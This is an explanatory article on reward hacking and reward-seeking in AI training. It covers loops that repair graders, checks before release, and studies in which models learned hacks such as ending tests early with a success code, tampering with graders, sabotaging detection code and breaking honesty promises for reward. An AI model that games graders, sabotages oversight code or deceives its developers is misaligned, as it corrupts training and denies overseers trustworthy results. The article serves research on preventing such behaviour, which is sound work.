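The cycle then repeats with the repaired grader, for up to ten rounds or until the hacker finds nothing more. On the Kenvue task, for example, the hacker might reply with both ratios. The fixer might then require that no ratio except 36.40 appears. An honest solver that answers 36.40 and adds a note about basic earnings would fail, so the fixer would have to try again, perhaps by requiring the reply to commit to 36.40 as its answer.

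Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash both to hack the graders and to fix them, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the repaired graders. It followed exploits that others had published in some attacks and had to find its own in the rest. KernelBench tasks require writing fast programs for graphics processors, and the grader checks both the output and the speed.

| Share that passes | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal-Bench, before and after |
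|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

One reason for the gap is that all the KernelBench tasks use the same grader, so a repair found on one task protects the others. Zhong and colleagues tested the final grader on a single task, using defences developed on 13 others. Each of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks has its own checks, which limits how many repairs they can share. The loop also blocks only the exploits its hacker finds, and people had devised all the known Terminal-Bench exploits. Some tasks can't be repaired. One requires the agent to erase a file securely, but inside the container a securely erased file looks the same as an ordinary deleted one.

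The 98% for honest attempts on KernelBench came only after an extra repair. To save computing, the researchers had replaced the solver with one reference solution. That solution never used the standard method of submitting a program, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method, and the loop's final grader rejected every honest attempt. The researchers then showed the fixer these failures and had it relax two defences. On Terminal-Bench, where a model did the solving, honest attempts still lost 11 points, so an agent that never cheats would appear to have got worse.

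Zeng, Zhong and colleagues later dealt with much of this. Their version first moves the grader into a separate container and copies over only the files the task requires, so the agent can't alter the grading software. To check each repair, a model reviews the change, the software replays earlier honest solutions, and a solver attempts the task afresh. The last check caught a repair that had passed all 11 replays but left out a file that a new, equally valid solution needed.

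They tested this version on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the attacker.

| Share that passes | Original grader | Separate container | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with the grading script visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

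When they ran the loop without the separate container, known exploits still worked 82.0% of the time. This suggests another reason for the earlier version's weak result on Terminal-Bench, where the known exploits tampered with the software around the task and the grader ran in the same container as the agent. The comparison isn't exact, since the attacking models and the sets of tasks differ.

The 63.1% figure matters for any benchmark that publishes its graders, as APEX-Agents 1.1 does. An agent that has seen the grading script, in training or by finding a copy, is much harder to defend against than one that has to guess what it checks.

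These experiments cover test scripts, not model judges. Mercor's staff took similar steps by hand when they revised APEX-Agents, which uses a model judge. They found an exploit, changed the judge, and measured how much honest work the new judge rejected. As with Terminal-Bench, the stricter grader wrongly failed more work.

### Checks before release

Builders can find many flaws before they use an environment to train or test agents. *SWE-Marathon* accepts a task only if the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. The first check shows that the grader accepts at least one honest solution, and the second shows that it doesn't reward doing nothing. A separate agent then looks for shortcuts, and people read the logs of a few ordinary attempts.

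*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, advises builders to ask whether an agent can get the reward without doing the task. It also advises them to rerun the normal solution after every fix to the grader, because a fix can make the task impossible. Rajan's results support running the solution over asking a model for its opinion. Of the tests that a model wrote to block known exploits, 61.9% also rejected the official repair. A model judge said that a new test blocked its exploit in 61 cases that execution could check, and it was wrong in 30 of them.

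For a task with a rubric, the equivalent is a short list of sample replies with known verdicts. The Kenvue task might have five.

| Reply | Right verdict | Fault if the judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 36.40 | Pass | The grader rejects correct work |
| An empty reply | Fail | The grader rewards doing nothing |
| 35.92 | Fail | The grader accepts the wrong earnings figure |
| 36.40 or 35.92 | Fail | The grader rewards hedging |
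| 36.40, with a note that basic earnings would give 35.92 | Pass | The grader punishes a useful note |

The fourth reply would have exposed the weakness that Mercor found in July, and the fifth tests for the side effect of fixing it. The task's maintainer can add a line to the list each time an agent finds another way to pass, and rerun the list whenever the judge or the rubric changes.

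## What models learn from rewards that can be gamed

If a judge accepts "36.40 or 35.92" for the Kenvue ratio, training on that judge can teach a model to hedge. The effect might be limited to hedging, or the model might also become more likely to cheat on tasks where the grader is sound.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, either in a prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they had chosen because those hacks worked there. One hack ended the test program early with a code that signals success.

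The model learned the hacks, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

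Three changes helped. One was preventing the model from hacking, and another was making the safety training more varied. The third was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable in this environment. The model still hacked, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model learns something general about itself when it cheats against its instructions but not when it uses a permitted shortcut.

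The experiment shows that the spread can happen. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the hacks and picked vulnerable environments. All the environments were also for coding. A hedged ratio looks much less like cheating than a sabotaged test does, so it may not have the same effect.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Rajan's audit measured how often test suites accept wrong code, but not what a model learns from them. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with the main analysis registered in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a small Qwen coding model with GRPO on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy got its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 additional tests per task, which catch far more mistakes. Zhang repeated the comparison with five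 random seeds and scored both copies on held-out tasks using the stricter kind of tests.

The copy trained on the leaky tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training than the other copy. It scored only 0.2 points lower on the held-out tasks. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum loss that Zhang had decided in advance to tolerate. Results were similar for two other small models.

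This was not because the false passes were harmless. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them for the Qwen model and found that about 48% contained incorrect code. In most of the rest, the stricter tests were at fault or the program timed out.

Training seems to have reinforced mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it to look for more. The untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs, and the share of false passes did not grow during training, even in a run twice as long. GRPO helps explain this because it rewards correct and false passes equally, so all the reward in a group goes to wrong code only when every pass in it is false. That happened in 12% to 14% of the groups that contained a pass.

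A small check before training predicted which tasks would produce false passes. Zhang sampled 16 attempts per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On the tasks this flagged, 46% of rewarded attempts were false passes, compared with 2% on the others. A builder of office tasks could do much the same by having an expert regrade a few passing deliverables for each task.

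Zhang limits the result to models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights writing short functions. Larger models are better at finding exploits. The pattern of errors also matters. In earlier work that Zhang reviews, training still worked with random errors in up to 15% of verdicts, because such errors average out. Repeatable false passes in arithmetic had effects ranging from slower progress to the model's collapse, depending on which wrong answers were rewarded.

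The two studies may have reached different results because Zhang's false passes read like honest attempts that happen to be wrong, while Anthropic's model knew it was defeating a test. The inoculation result also suggests that this knowledge is what generalizes. But the models differed greatly in size, and nobody has yet compared honest mistakes with deliberate hacks in the same model, so relying on this distinction would be risky for developers.

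### Working for the grader

A model can also learn to seek reward without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what would score well and acting on it. For example, a reward-seeking model might hold back from faking a test result because a grader would probably notice. Its behaviour is fine, but it loses that reason to behave well when nobody is checking.

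A reward-seeking model is hard to detect, because it acts like one whose goal is to do the job whenever the grader rewards doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader's preference. They do this by training it on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides rather than stating the preference in the prompt, since a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer the tester seems to want.

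One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models respond, so there is no behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, then

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

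If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move further.

The method needs the two parties to have conflicting preferences. In a first version, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and models often assumed that everyone else agreed with it. To check the final version, they trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

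They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either against a fictional EU law, so later versions were not just more suggestible.

In a more worrying test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

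| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the 9% is the more striking result. The model could keep its promise, and mostly did once it believed the grader would reward it.

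These results come from one training run, and OpenAI never released the versions tested. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and nearly all the tasks were coding, where a model has the most practice being graded. The documents might also be biased toward the grader in a way the researchers missed. The o3 run cannot show that *faulty* graders caused the change, because paying attention to a sound grader also earns reward.

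A copy of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training a model to cheat thus seems to make it more responsive to graders' preferences in general, even on trivial matters such as which kind of loop to use.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This was a course project on a single model family, and Olmo's training may have been too short or its graders too simple to produce reward-seeking. The finding is still evidence against the o3 result being a general consequence of reinforcement learning.

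Anthropic, another developer, has found some supporting evidence in its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward, so the model had been using that representation.

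### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A theory of which traits training strengthens would help explain why o3 changed and Olmo did not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces one called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the change in how often a model shows a trait and divides that change among the training pressures that produced it.

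The idea of selection is easiest to see in an older formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to GRPO. Let z be 1 if an attempt has some trait and 0 otherwise, and let w be the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the change in the trait's average frequency is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz].

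The first term is selection. A trait spreads if training tends to make attempts that have it more likely, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait within the same attempt. It is zero for a trait visible in the text, such as hedging, but can be nonzero for the model's internal activity, which can change for the same text as the weights change.

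Suppose 20% of a model's replies to the Kenvue request hedge, and the judge passes all of them and half of the other replies. If a training step makes every passing reply 10% more likely, hedging rises from 20% to 22%. The whole 2-point increase comes from selection. If the judge failed every hedge instead, the same step would cut hedging to about 18.7%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on features inside a model that was learning school mathematics. The researchers froze the part of the model where they measured the features, which removed the transmission term, and the equation accurately predicted how the features changed over 20 training steps. This confirms that the equation accounts for the changes correctly, but it doesn't tell a developer in advance which traits will correlate with reward.

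The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to predict one such case, in which reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. A model can practice a trick that works in only one environment in up to 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in at most 10 attempts if there are 10,000. It can practice working out what the grader will check in all 100,000 attempts either way. In the essay's simulations, even a habit that was very rare at the start could become dominant if there were enough different environments.

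The simulations assume that thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. They also assume that getting better at the work itself doesn't help a reward-seeking model, which the essay describes as unrealistic. The essay leaves out penalties for long reasoning, which would reduce the net benefit of thinking about the grader.

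The prediction is awkward for developers, because training in many different environments is also the best-supported way to make useful skills carry over and to avoid losses elsewhere. Varied training reinforces any habit that raises reward in many environments, which includes comparing dates carefully and rechecking files as well as seeking reward. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

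Returning to narrow training would therefore give up a known benefit to avoid a predicted harm. Repairing the graders is a better response because it removes the extra reward for gaming them, but it may not be enough. Højmark and colleagues argue that a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that wants to do the work, in which case training would not favor either. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and then measure how far the grader's scores differ from users' ratings for each copy.

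### Fewer hacks

The practitioners Barber and Denain interviewed for their January 2026 article still ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become less likely to hack rewards over the previous year. That improvement hasn't held for every model since. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent harness.

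A drop in hacking is also less reassuring than it seems, for the reason Meinke gives. A model may hack less because it has come to prefer honest work or because it expects better graders to catch it, and counting hacks can't show which.
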